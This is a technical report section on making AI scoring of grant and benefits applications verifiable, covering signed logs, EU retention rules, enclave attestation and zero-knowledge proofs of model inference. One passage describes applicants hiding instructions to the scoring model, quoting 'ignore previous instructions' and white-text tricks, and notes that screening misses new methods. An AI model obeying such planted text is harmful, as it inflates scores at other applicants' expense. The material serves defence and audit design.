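Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much a prototype slows down when it waits for each record to be stored before returning a receipt. The prototype checks each request to an AI system against a fixed rule, writes a record and returns a signed receipt. In its buffered mode, it returns the receipt before the record has reached the disk and marks the receipt as not durable. In its synchronised modes, it first waits for the operating system to confirm that the data are in storage. On one Apple M4 Pro computer with four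 parallel workers, the buffered mode handled 27,193 requests per second with a median delay of 141.9 microseconds. The synchronised modes handled about 242 per second with a median delay of 16.0 milliseconds. Extra workers did not raise the synchronised rate, because the software stores records one at a time to keep their numbers in order.

A grant fund would hardly notice a slowdown by a factor of more than a hundred. At 242 records per second, 1,200 records take five seconds, and a language model needs far longer than 16 milliseconds to assess an application. A fund therefore has no good reason to release a score before its record is safely stored. A benefits agency would need about 28 hours to record 24 million scored claims at this rate, but it could split the work across several machines if it kept a separate numbered log on each.

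These figures come from one machine and a very simple rule, and other disks will give different results. But they are carefully documented, partly because the software released with Beshane's earlier paper did not reproduce that paper's performance figures. The signed receipt may be more useful to applicants than the speed. Anyone with a receipt can demand the matching record, and an operator who cannot produce it has evidently lost or removed it.

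### False, missing and repeated entries

The measures described so far protect an entry after the software has written it, but they do not show that the entry was true. A program can load the draft rubric and write the declared rubric's commitment in the log, by mistake or because somebody configured it to. The chain, the tree and the timestamp would then preserve a false statement. Beshane says that the prototype does not verify the model name or the time that other software supplies, and does not prove that a model ran. Detecting false entries requires evidence about the computation itself, such as a statement from secure hardware, a cryptographic proof or a second run. Human steps are even harder to verify. A log can show that Officer B had the case open for twenty seconds but not that the officer read it, though a tribunal may draw its own conclusions from the time recorded.

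A log also cannot show that it is complete. If the fund numbers cases only when it assesses them, it can lose an application and still have an unbroken series from 1 to 1,199. Numbering each case at submission fixes this. The applicant immediately gets a signed receipt with the case number, such as 417, and the hash of the submitted file. When the call closes, the fund lodges the total, 1,200, with the audit office. Every number must then lead to a result or a recorded withdrawal, so anyone who checks the series can see a gap. Beshane's software similarly will not restart from a log with a missing number, and it stops if it fails to write an entry. A log of this kind would have settled how many of the rejected CRANE proposals a person had opened.

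Repeated runs are the hardest departure from the declared procedure to rule out. Suppose an application's total score varies across runs with an average of 57 and a standard deviation of 2, and the pass mark is 60. If the scores follow a bell curve, a single run has about a 7% chance of passing, but the best of ten runs has about a 50% chance. If the operator logged only the best run, the record would not show that the other nine took place.

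The fund should log every run, including tests and failures. The first entry, made before the run starts, should contain the case number, the run number, the hash of the input and the seed. A later entry records the result. If an operator abandons a run because they dislike the score, the first entry remains and somebody has to explain it. To make the logging hard to avoid, the fund can put the model behind a single gateway that records each request. Racioppi's design does this for AI agents, and the tools behind the gateway accept requests only from it. The system is still being built and has no test results yet.

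A gateway does not prevent an operator from copying an open-weight model to another computer and experimenting there. The declared rule for setting the seed removes most of this risk, because the operator can't use any other seed in the official run.

### How long EU law requires agencies to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used to decide on benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the times of each use, the matching input data and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not specify that a benefits system's log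 must identify the rubric, contain each score or resist tampering. A log could therefore meet the Act's general aims without showing an applicant why they scored 59.4.

Agencies that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* places the same duty on the system's provider. Each must keep only the logs under its own control, so an agency that uses a commercial model should have a contract that gives it access to the supplier's logs. For benefits systems, these duties apply from 2 December 2027, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

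If the fund keeps the log for only six months, it could delete it before an appeal ends. In the example, the fund scored the application on 14 July. Suppose it sent its decision on 11 September, the applicant took a month to request an internal review, and the review took two months, ending on 11 December. If the six months ran from the assessment, the fund could delete the log on 14 January, when an outside appeal had barely started. Benefit disputes can begin even later. In the UK, where the Act does not apply, a claimant normally has one month to ask the department to reconsider a Universal Credit decision, but it can accept a late request up to 13 months after the decision.

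Claimants have a decent argument for longer retention based on the phrase about an appropriate period, since a benefits decision can be challenged and its evidence should last as long as the challenge can. An agency should settle the matter in advance, and can do so by promising in its declared procedure to keep each record until the last appeal deadline has passed and to suspend deletion in any case still in dispute.

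### Deleting personal data without breaking the log

Organisations also cannot keep every assessment record forever, because a record may contain a person's health, income or career history. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires organisations to keep identifiable data no longer than its purpose requires. It also gives people a right to have data erased, with exceptions that include data needed for legal claims. The AI Act leaves these rules intact, as the European Union confirmed in its 2026 amendments. A fund can usually justify keeping a full record while an appeal is possible, but it will find it harder to justify keeping every application for ten years in case of an audit.

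Deletion can also look like tampering. If the chain contains the records themselves, nobody can recalculate *h*₄₁₇ after the fund has deleted record 417. The fund can partly solve this by keeping the application and the record in a separate store and putting only their hashes in the log. It can then delete the contents and leave the chain or tree intact. Racioppi recommends this for sensitive values, as a way to hold less personal data.

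Beshane warns that a plain hash protects short values badly, and the three criterion scores are as easy to guess as the rubric's weights. So the software should add a secret random value here too, and the fund should delete that value together with the data. A fingerprint that the fund can link to a person through a case number may still count as personal data.

The fund can keep more of the evidence if it hashes each field separately. Kao's design does this and makes every hash the same length, partly because an entry's length can reveal information about its contents. After the appeal period, the fund could delete the application, the scores and the officer's notes but keep the model, rubric and settings lines in readable form. Years later, an auditor could still check those lines against the log and establish that the fund had used the draft rubric, and on how many cases, without learning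 who the applicants were.

The auditor could not reconstruct an individual assessment from what was left. If the fund sends each applicant their record, the random values and the inclusion proof with the decision letter, an applicant who keeps them can prove what the record contained long after the fund has deleted it. The fund should also log each deletion, with its date and the retention rule that required it. Otherwise, an appeal body that finds a fingerprint without its record cannot tell whether the record was deleted routinely or to destroy evidence.

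## Proving what ran with secure hardware

Secure hardware can expose a false log entry, such as one that names the declared rubric when the software loaded a draft version. The processor itself hashes what it loads and signs the result with a key that nobody at the fund can use.

Engineers call the protected part of such a computer a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine, so even an administrator with full control of the operating system should not be able to read or change what is inside. Phones use small enclaves for fingerprint checks and secret keys, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes. Server versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which can hold a language model.

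### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance what an enclave loaded. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, names the participants in *RFC 9334*. The attester is the machine that supplies evidence about itself, the verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. In the invented example, these could be the fund's server, the audit office and the appeal body. The procedure has six steps.

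1. The server starts the enclave. The processor hashes the scoring software, the model, the rubric, the prompt template and the settings, and combines the hashes into a single value, the measurement.
2. The audit office sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce together with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The result is the attestation report.
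4. The audit office checks the signature against the maker's certificate chain. The maker's main key vouches for the processor's key, usually through one or two keys in between, so the fund cannot imitate a genuine processor in software.
5. The audit office checks that the nonce is the one it sent. If the fund reused a report from before somebody changed the rubric, the nonce would be wrong.
6. The audit office compares the measurement with the value it calculates from the reference manifest.

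The measurement works like the hash chain in the log. If *f*₁ to *f*₅ are the fingerprints of the five components, the processor calculates

*m*ᵢ = H(*m*ᵢ₋₁, *f*ᵢ)

and signs *m*₅. The rubric is the third component, and its fingerprint is the commitment, 3fa0… for the declared version and 9c41… for the draft. Loading the draft leaves *m*₁ and *m*₂ as they were but changes *m*₃, *m*₄ and *m*₅.

Step 6 needs a manifest that the verifier's software can read. The IETF has been working on a common format, but its *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still listed the format as a draft in March 2026. A fund and an audit office that want to start now may have to agree on their own format.

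### Bicakci's design for grant evaluation

Bicakci has designed a way for a grant scheme to use remote attestation, involving four parties. The applicant submits a proposal, and the agency assesses it using a rubric it keeps confidential. The model provider supplies the weights and the machines, although an agency that runs an open-weight model can do this itself. The auditor, which may be an appeal board, verifies individual assessments for an aggrieved applicant or examines the scheme as a regulator.

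Bicakci considers six threats. The design deals with some of them much better than others.

| Threat | Countermeasure | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant tailors a proposal to the model's preferences | The model and rubric stay inside the enclave | Applicants can infer some preferences from who wins |
| An applicant hides instructions to the model | Software screens the text first | New hiding methods can get past the screening |
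| Somebody changes a score afterwards | The enclave signs the output before releasing it | Somebody has to check the signature |
| The agency uses the wrong model or rubric | The verifier compares the measurement with the manifest | The manifest itself may be wrong |
| Somebody alters the application before assessment | The bundle contains hashes of the original file and the cleaned text | Extraction takes place outside the enclave |
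| A cloud operator reads the rubric or the weights | The processor encrypts the enclave's memory | Timing and power use can leak information |

An application passes through five layers.

1. Outside the enclave, software hashes the submitted file, extracts and screens the text, hashes the cleaned version and logs both hashes.
2. The enclave starts, the processor produces its attestation report, and an outside verifier compares the measurement with the manifest.
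3. Inside the enclave, software checks the cleaned text against the logged hash, assembles the prompt and runs the model.
4. Still inside, it collects the evidence into a bundle and signs it.
5. The bundle leaves the enclave and goes into a log that reveals later changes.

The second layer could have prevented the mistake in the example. The measurement would not have matched the approved one, and the fund could have loaded the right file before the model scored any applications. But somebody has to act on the mismatch. A fund could ensure this by encrypting the applications and leaving the key with the audit office, which would release it only to an enclave with the approved measurement.

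The signed bundle has eight fields. The last column shows what it might contain for the applicant who received 59.4, case 417.

| Field | Contents | Case 417 |
|---|---|---|
| *H*orig | Hash of the submitted file | 5d0e… |
| *H*can | Hash of the cleaned text | a83b… |
| *H*I | Hash of the full prompt, including the rubric and the cleaned text | e6f7… |
| *H*O | Hash of the model's output | c19a… |
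| *M* | Measurement of the enclave | b27c… |
| *A* | The processor's attestation report | Signature over b27c…, the nonce and the time |
| *τ* | Time from a trusted timestamping service | 14 July, 10:32 |
| *O* | The output itself | Quality 72, feasibility 44, benefit 65, with written reasons |

The enclave signs these fields with a key that it generates when it starts and never releases. The attestation report authenticates that key, which ties every bundle to one start of one enclave. One report can therefore support all 1,200 assessments in a round.

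The specification has two omissions that a developer would need to fix. Bicakci's formula for the attestation report includes the measurement, the nonce and the time but not the signing key, although the scheme depends on the report to certify that key. Bicakci also says the bundle will include a record of suspicious content, but lists no field for it.

### Five checks on the applicant's bundle

Suppose the applicant appeals, and the software has wrongly recorded the declared rubric, 3fa0…, in the fund's log. The appeal body obtains the bundle, the manifest and the maker's certificates, and runs Bicakci's five checks.

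1. Does the attestation signature lead back to the maker? It does, so a genuine processor produced the report.
2. Does the measurement match the manifest? The manifest gives 44d9… and the bundle has b27c…, so this check fails.
3. Does the output match its hash? It does, so nobody has changed the scores of 72, 44 and 65 since the model produced them.
4. Does the hash of the submitted file match the original in the fund's submission system? It does. The applicant's own copy is a better comparison, since the fund controls its system.
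5. Does the timestamp come from a trusted service, and is it earlier than the complaint? It does and it is.

The fund could not repair the second check by typing 44d9… into the bundle, because the processor's signature covers b27c….

A failed measurement shows that some component differed from the manifest, but not which one. An unannounced security update would produce the same failure. To find the cause, the appeal body can obtain the draft rubric, calculate its commitment, 9c41…, and replace 3fa0… with it in the manifest's fingerprints. If the recalculated measurement is b27c…, the fund loaded the draft and everything else was as declared. The appeal body can also use the hash of the prompt, which none of the five checks uses, by assembling the prompt with each rubric and seeing which version hashes to e6f7….

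Recalculating the total with the declared weights then gives 64.3, as before. This corrects the weights but assumes that the model would have given the same three scores with the declared rubric in its prompt, which only another run could test.

### Departures that pass all five checks

The draft weights could also enter the calculation after the enclave has finished. Suppose the enclave loads the declared rubric and signs the three criterion scores, but the ordinary software that adds them up still uses the draft weights. All five checks pass, and the applicant still receives 59.4. The appeal body would discover this only by recalculating the total itself. A fund can avoid this by calculating the total inside the enclave and including it in the signed output.

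Text extraction has a similar weakness. The hash of the cleaned text shows only that the model received what the extraction software produced, and that software may have dropped the applicant's budget table. An auditor can run the declared version of the software on the original file and check whether the result hashes to a83b…. This works if the software always gives the same result for the same file and the fund has kept the right version. The fund could instead extract the text inside the enclave, but software that reads PDFs is large and complicated, and an applicant could craft a file to exploit a flaw in it.

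The bundle also has no field for a run number or a seed. Without a run number, only a log that numbers every run can show whether a fund kept the best of several genuine bundles. The declared rule might require the seed to depend on the application's reference number. The seed would then change from case to case, so it could not be part of a measurement that the processor makes once at the start. The enclave should add the run number and the seed to each bundle before signing it.

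All of this evidence also depends on the manifest, and Bicakci recognises the conflict of interest when an agency maintains its own.

The bundle deliberately excludes the human decision because Bicakci's panel records it separately. If CRANE had used this system, it could have produced a flawless bundle for every proposal that its AI triage rejected without a person reading it. The bundles would have shown which model rejected the proposals and when, but would not have addressed the applicants' main complaint that no person had looked at them.

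Bicakci reports no implementation or measurements, and advises agencies to measure the cost in their own systems. The design is carefully specified, but an agency would need other evidence that it works in practice.

### Hidden instructions in applications

An applicant may try to change the score by hiding an instruction to the model, which leaves everything the fund declared unchanged. Bicakci's screening software looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and for commands to award a high mark. It also flags unusual amounts of blank space, which may conceal white text, and any instructions in the file's metadata.

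Bicakci accepts that new techniques will get past these rules. If one does, the declared model runs with the declared rubric on the submitted text and produces an inflated score. The enclave signs that score, and all five checks pass. Other applicants near the pass mark or the budget limit lose out and have no way of knowing. The bundle is still useful once somebody suspects a trick, because the hash of the submitted file ties the applicant to the exact document that contained it.

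Screening can also flag innocent applicants. A researcher who applies to a cyber security call such as CRANE's may propose to study this attack and quote examples of it. Bicakci suggests making detection a scored attribute of the assessment, but a person should read the flagged passage before any applicant loses points.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) addresses hidden instructions in a different setting. The system runs AI agents inside an enclave so that regulators can examine the agents' behaviour before release. A planning model first lists the actions the task requires, using only the user's request. A monitor then blocks any attempted action that differs from the plan. In tests with three models, the monitor blocked every attempt to use a tool outside the plan.

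This protection doesn't extend to grant scoring. An agent tricked into sending an email does something visibly wrong, but a grading model is supposed to produce a number, and an inflated 72 looks the same as a deserved one. Duddu and colleagues suggest that for ordinary chatbots, a second model could judge whether each answer is appropriate to its input. A fund could try that too, but the second model would process the same document, and the same trick might work on it.

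### A prototype with measurements

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the working system closest to Bicakci's design. It is designed to let an auditor test a company's AI model for safety when the company will not reveal the model and the auditor will not reveal the test questions. Both parties check the enclave's attestation and then send the enclave their encrypted files. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result that includes hashes of the model, the test software and the questions. When members of the public later use the model, a second enclave loads it, stops if its hash differs from the tested model's, and attaches evidence to each answer. A grant fund could use the same arrangement, with an application in place of a user's question.

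The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time could use only ordinary processors, not the graphics processors that normally run language models. They chose Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and compressed it to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They tested four set-ups with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

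| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Same hourly price, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Knowledge questions correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave ran only about 10% slower than the same number of unprotected cores, but it cost 2.2 times as much per token (a piece of text, usually a word or part of one), mainly because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues report that their system cost 21.7 times as much per token as a graphics processor, but that figure is for the unprotected cores. Based on their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The graphics processor also ran the model uncompressed, which helps to explain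 its better answers.

For the fund, the delay would matter more than the money. If each application and its assessment come to 6,000 tokens, a round of 1,200 applications needs 7.2 million tokens. At these rates, one enclave would take about 45 days and cost about $420, while the graphics processor would take ten hours and cost about $9. Ten enclaves would take less than five days for the same total price as one.

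The prototype's evidence also depends on ordinary software working correctly. Large files such as the model's weights have to enter a Nitro enclave after it has started, so the processor measures only the software present at startup. That software then hashes the weights and passes the hash to the hardware to sign. A bug in it could produce a valid signature on the wrong hash. Schnabl and colleagues would therefore publish the enclave's base software and build instructions, so that anyone can rebuild it and confirm the measurement.

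KNOX has a comparable gap because the processor's report covers the state of the machine at the start but does not directly cover the restrictions that the software applies for each prompt. Duddu and colleagues propose adding these restrictions to a measurement that the processor updates while it runs, but leave that as future work.

### Costs on graphics processors

Attestation adds much less overhead now that graphics processors support it. Nvidia's H100 and its successors have a confidential mode that extends the enclave from the main processor to the graphics processor, encrypts data travelling between them, and produces a separate attestation report.

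Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured the speed of two models on a single H100, with and without protection. The machine handled 11.5% to 21.1% more work without protection. At a fixed rate of requests, protection lengthened the average wait for the first token by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one. They advise operators of similar systems to start by reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity. They ran the tests with the Secure Boot security feature switched off, so they measured speed on a system that was not fully secured.

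The newer B200 can lose less performance. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), from the company Confidential.ai, found a loss of 1% to 3% with well-configured software, compared with 30% to 40% with standard software. Most of the avoidable loss came from the way programs send work to the graphics processor. Each command passes through an encrypted channel, which adds at least 12 microseconds, and a model may need nearly 200 commands for every step of its output. In a synthetic test, each step took 2.4 times as long as without protection when the software sent commands one by one, but only 4% longer when it recorded the whole sequence and sent it as a unit.

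They also ran a model with 229 billion weights across four and across eight graphics processors. This removes a limit of the technology that Schnabl and colleagues had named, the lack of support for multiple graphics processors. Gemma 3 27B, the best model in the grant-scoring study by Thelwall and colleagues, needs only one B200.

Producing the evidence takes little extra time. KNOX, which combines Intel TDX with an H100, takes about four milliseconds to produce a hardware report and about a tenth of a millisecond to sign inside the enclave. It records hashes of the model's weights, input and output, much as Bicakci proposes, and adds less than 1% to the running time of a model already inside an enclave. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests a wider range of facts about models and their data on the same hardware and adds less than 11% to the time for common operations.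 *EnclaveX* (2026) adds attestation of individual applications to that of a protected virtual machine with an H200, which makes attestation about 1% slower.

This overhead matters little for a grant round, because a fund that has weeks to decide can wait even a quarter longer for a ten-hour job. A benefits agency that scores millions of claims would notice the difference between 3% and 40% overhead, and would need staff or contractors who can configure the software properly.

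Attestation could also help with closed commercial models, whose weights a fund cannot hash. The supplier could publish the hash and run the model in an enclave, so the fund could confirm that the same weights were used from the first application to the last. Bicakci points to a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model this way and publishes its approved versions of the model, software and system prompt. The supplier has to offer such a service, because a fund that only sends requests to an ordinary commercial model gains nothing by putting its own part of the system in an enclave.

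### Whom an appeal body still has to trust

The appeal body no longer has to trust the fund about what its server loaded, but it does have to trust several other parties. The most important is the hardware maker, because anyone with the maker's signing keys could produce a valid report for any measurement. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which report to trust. This strengthens the evidence but also increases the risk of exposing the model or the questions, since a flaw in any one of the systems could reveal them.

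An independent reviewer also has to read the software inside the enclave, since a signature over a program with a hidden fault proves only that the faulty program ran. If the audit office uses an online service to check attestation reports, the office depends on whoever runs that service. Zero-knowledge proofs offer a stronger mathematical guarantee and do not rely on a chip maker, but Bicakci considers them too slow for the models that grant assessment needs.

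Researchers continue to publish weaknesses in these processors, including one in AMD's that allows forged attestation reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The makers' response depends largely on what access an attacker needs. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains that physical attacks of the kind researchers had reported are outside the scope of its protection. AMD takes a similar position in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* on an attack that requires physical access, but it still issued fixes. For a weakness that an administrator can exploit without physical access, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes that the company has released or plans to release.

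The exclusion of physical attacks matters a great deal here because an appeal body has to consider whether the fund itself tampered with the evidence, whereas cloud customers mostly worry about outsiders and other tenants. A fund that keeps the server in its own building has the physical access needed for the attacks that the makers exclude. Its evidence is more convincing if it rents the machine from a provider whose data centre its staff cannot enter, although the appeal body then has to assume that the provider would not help the fund tamper with it.

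Evidence can also lose value if a flaw is later found in the processor that produced it. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how the company updates the trusted parts of its systems after a flaw, so that relying parties can use attestation to check for the update. An appeal body that hears a case in November should find out whether the processor had the updates available on 14 July, and whether researchers have since found a flaw in that version. If they have, it helps for the audit office to have held the bundle's hash since July. This rules out forgery by anybody who learned of the flaw when it was published in the autumn, but not by somebody who already knew of it in July.

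## Proving the computation with cryptography

An appeal body that relies on secure hardware has to trust the company that made the chip. A cryptographic proof removes that dependence. The fund can run the assessment on any machine, which produces the score and a proof file that the appeal body can check using only mathematics. Physical access to the server doesn't help the fund's staff forge this file.

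### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. In the invented example, the fund is the prover and the appeal body is the verifier. The statement would be that the model and rubric behind the published commitments give this application this score. Both sides know the commitments, the application and the score. The fund doesn't have to reveal the rubric, the model's weights or the random values used in the commitments.

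Such a proof system needs the three properties that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) sets out for audits of AI models.

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the verifier accepts, the fund really does hold a model and a rubric that match the commitments and give that score. A cheat has only a negligible chance of success.
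- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

The usual construction starts by rewriting the computation as a long list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, 2025). The prover commits to the intermediate results. Software then combines the equations for all the steps into one polynomial, a formula such as 3x² + 2x + 7, which equals zero everywhere if every step is correct. If any step is wrong, the polynomial equals zero at no more than *d* points, where *d* is its degree. The verifier tests one point at random. With a degree of a million and 2^124 possible points, a forgery would pass less than once in 10^31 attempts.

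The verifier therefore doesn't have to repeat the computation. It also doesn't have to be present when the proof is made, because the prover can derive the random point by hashing its own earlier messages. The proof is a self-contained file that an appeal body can check months later.

### Proving the weighted total

Suppose the fund keeps its weights of 50, 20 and 30 secret but gives applicants their three criterion scores. It can then prove that each total is correct with Pedersen commitments, an older kind of commitment that allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. These commitments use two public numbers, *g* and *h*, chosen so that nobody knows which power of *g* equals *h*. All calculations use remainders after division by a very large prime.

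1. Before the call opens, the fund publishes a commitment to each weight: *C*₁ = *g*^50 · *h*^*ρ*₁, *C*₂ = *g*^20 · *h*^*ρ*₂ and *C*₃ = *g*^30 · *h*^*ρ*₃. The three values of *ρ* are random and secret.
2. The applicant scores 72, 44 and 65. Anyone can calculate *C*₁^72 · *C*₂^44 · *C*₃^65. The exponents of *g* add up to 72 × 50 + 44 × 20 + 65 × 30 = 6,430, so the result is a commitment to 6,430, or 64.3 points.
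3. The fund reveals the total and *r* = 72*ρ*₁ + 44*ρ*₂ + 65*ρ*₃. The appeal body checks that *g*^6430 · *h*^*r* gives the same result.

This takes a laptop a fraction of a second. A fund that used the draft weights would have to open the same commitment as 5,940, which it cannot do.

The check reveals nothing about the weights beyond what can be inferred from the total, but the total reveals a lot. Of the 171 possible sets of weights in multiples of 5%, only five give a total of 64.3 for scores of 72, 44 and 65. If this applicant shares scores and totals with the one who scored 55, 75 and 50 and received 57.5, only the true weights fit both results. No proof system can prevent this, because the information is in the results.

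A fund that discloses only "pass" or "fail" has to prove that a hidden total is at least 60. In hundredths, the margin here is 6,430 − 6,000 = 430, which is 000110101110 in twelve binary digits. The fund commits to each digit, proves that each is 0 or 1, and proves that together they make up the margin. A total of 5,940 has a margin of −60, which becomes a very large positive number in arithmetic with remainders and doesn't fit in twelve digits.

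### Why a language model is harder

The weighted total takes three multiplications and two additions. A model with 32 billion weights performs roughly 32 billion multiplications for every token, and an application is thousands of tokens long. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion committed values for one text of 16,384 tokens. These values don't fit in the computer's memory, so the software works through the model layer by layer and recalculates values instead of storing them.

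Many steps require operations other than addition and multiplication, such as the exponentials and division used to turn a model's raw scores into probabilities. Proof systems handle these functions with lookup tables, which list every permitted input with its output. The prover shows that each input-output pair it used appears in the table. Solberg's longest test on that model needed 720 billion lookups.

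Proofs also need whole numbers, whereas language models normally use decimals, which the processor rounds at each step. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 100 if the machine adds from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Graphics processors change the order depending on the software and on how many requests they handle at once. A tiny difference in the result can change one token and then every token after it.

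Solberg therefore converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes how each result is rounded. The proof uses remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion, so it treats 5 and that prime plus 5 as the same number. A prover could exploit this, so the system must keep every intermediate result small enough to rule it out.

The whole-number version is in effect a different model. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, its most likely token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. A fund that wants proofs must declare the whole-number version, test it on past applications and use it for the real scoring. If the fund scored applicants with the original instead, the proofs would cover a model that wasn't used to assess them.

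### Measured proving costs

Until recently, measurements supported Bicakci's view that proofs are too slow for grant assessment. *zkGPT*, a 2025 system by Qu, Sun and colleagues, took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor to prove a computation by GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights, according to Solberg. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds on 32 processor threads for GPT-2 Large with a text of just 16 tokens. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

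Two systems from November 2026 advanced this kind of proof. Solberg's system proves the computation of open-weight models on a single graphics processor. FlashProve, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), proves the computation of a version of Llama 4 with 401 billion weights. The FlashProve times below come from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a way to check a model's output with less computation, and all the other figures come from Solberg.

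| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 4 (FlashProve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text covered | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 4,096 tokens | One token after a 1,024-token prompt |
| Graphics processor | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 |
| Time to prove | 92.5 s | 397.5 s | 84.7 s | 58.8 s |
| Main memory | 108 GB | 188 GB | 77 GB | 260 GB |
| Size of proof | 141 MB | 362 MB | 111 MB | 18.8 MB |
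| Time to check | 19 s | 40 s | 20 s | 21 s |
| Hides the weights | No | No | No | Yes |

For Qwen2.5-32B, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Despite these large overheads, Bicakci's objection no longer holds for open-weight models of around 30 billion weights. Gemma 3 27B, the best grant scorer in the study by Thelwall and colleagues, is about that size, though it would need its own whole-number version.

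FlashProve is currently less suited to grant assessment. A full application is longer than 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof covers only the next token. If the model writes its reasons and then a score, such a proof would show that the model produced the score from those reasons, but not that it wrote the reasons. FlashProve also does not check random sampling. Solberg's proofs cover every token of the reply and derive the seed partly from a random number that the client supplies. If the audit office supplied one such number per application, it would prevent the fund from rerunning an assessment with new seeds to get a score it preferred.

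Solberg's system is weak on secrecy because it is not zero-knowledge. The verifier needs the full prompt, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. Neither matters if the weights are public and the appeal body may read the rubric, but the fund could not give the proof to an applicant who may not see the rubric. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes proofs that hide the system prompt, which could contain a rubric. One such proof, for a 152-token exchange with a model of only 0.6 billion weights, took 3,878 seconds on a consumer graphics processor, about 1,009 times as long as running the model. Hiding a long rubric while proving a large model therefore still takes a lot of computing time.

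### Proving every case or only the disputed ones

At Solberg's speeds, an application and assessment totalling 6,000 tokens would take about 140 seconds to prove. Proving all 1,200 applications would take one graphics processor about two days and cost roughly $120 at the $2.50 hourly rental price that Solberg uses. The proofs would fill about 200 gigabytes. Scoring each application ten times, as Thelwall and colleagues did, would raise the total to 19 days and $1,200. A grant fund could afford that, but an agency with 24 million claims could not sensibly prove them all.

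The fund would spend less if it proved a case only when somebody disputed it. The whole-number model always gives the same output for the same input and seed, so the fund can produce the proof months later if it has kept the files. Proving case 417 alone would cost about ten cents. The proof would show which scores the declared procedure gives for this application, but not what the server did on 14 July. The fund could not produce a proof for any other scores.

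Scaramuzza and colleagues' framework, ZKMLOps, handles the work around a zero-knowledge proof: choosing what to prove, storing the committed files, running the proof software and tracking the audit. In tests with two proof systems, on models for tabular data and image models of increasing size, the framework added a small, stable overhead. The researchers also compared full zero-knowledge proofs with secure hardware, sampling and joint computation by several parties. They concluded that full proofs were the right choice for audits on demand, where the lighter methods could not match their guarantees of confidentiality and correctness. For high-volume services, they discuss lighter methods, including one that proves a random sample of requests and ties the rest to a hash chain.

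Sampling is good at detecting changes that affect many people. Suppose the audit office picks 60 of the 1,200 applications at random after the scores are final. The sample would almost certainly include some of the affected cases if the fund switched rubrics halfway through the round, but it would miss a prompt that an officer altered for one friend 95% of the time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampling inside the model by proving only some of its layers, and includes a run on the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. Most of its timings are single measurements.

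### Certified models that fail on new data

A public body might also want a certificate that its model is accurate or fair. The supplier commits to the model, proves that it passed the auditor's test, and later proves that each score came from the same model. Luck and colleagues show that the certificate can be worthless even when every proof in this sequence is valid.

If the supplier knows the audit data before it commits to a model, it can forge training data so that a model honestly trained on that data passes the audit but performs badly on other data. In one experiment, a model achieved over 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not expose the forgery. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

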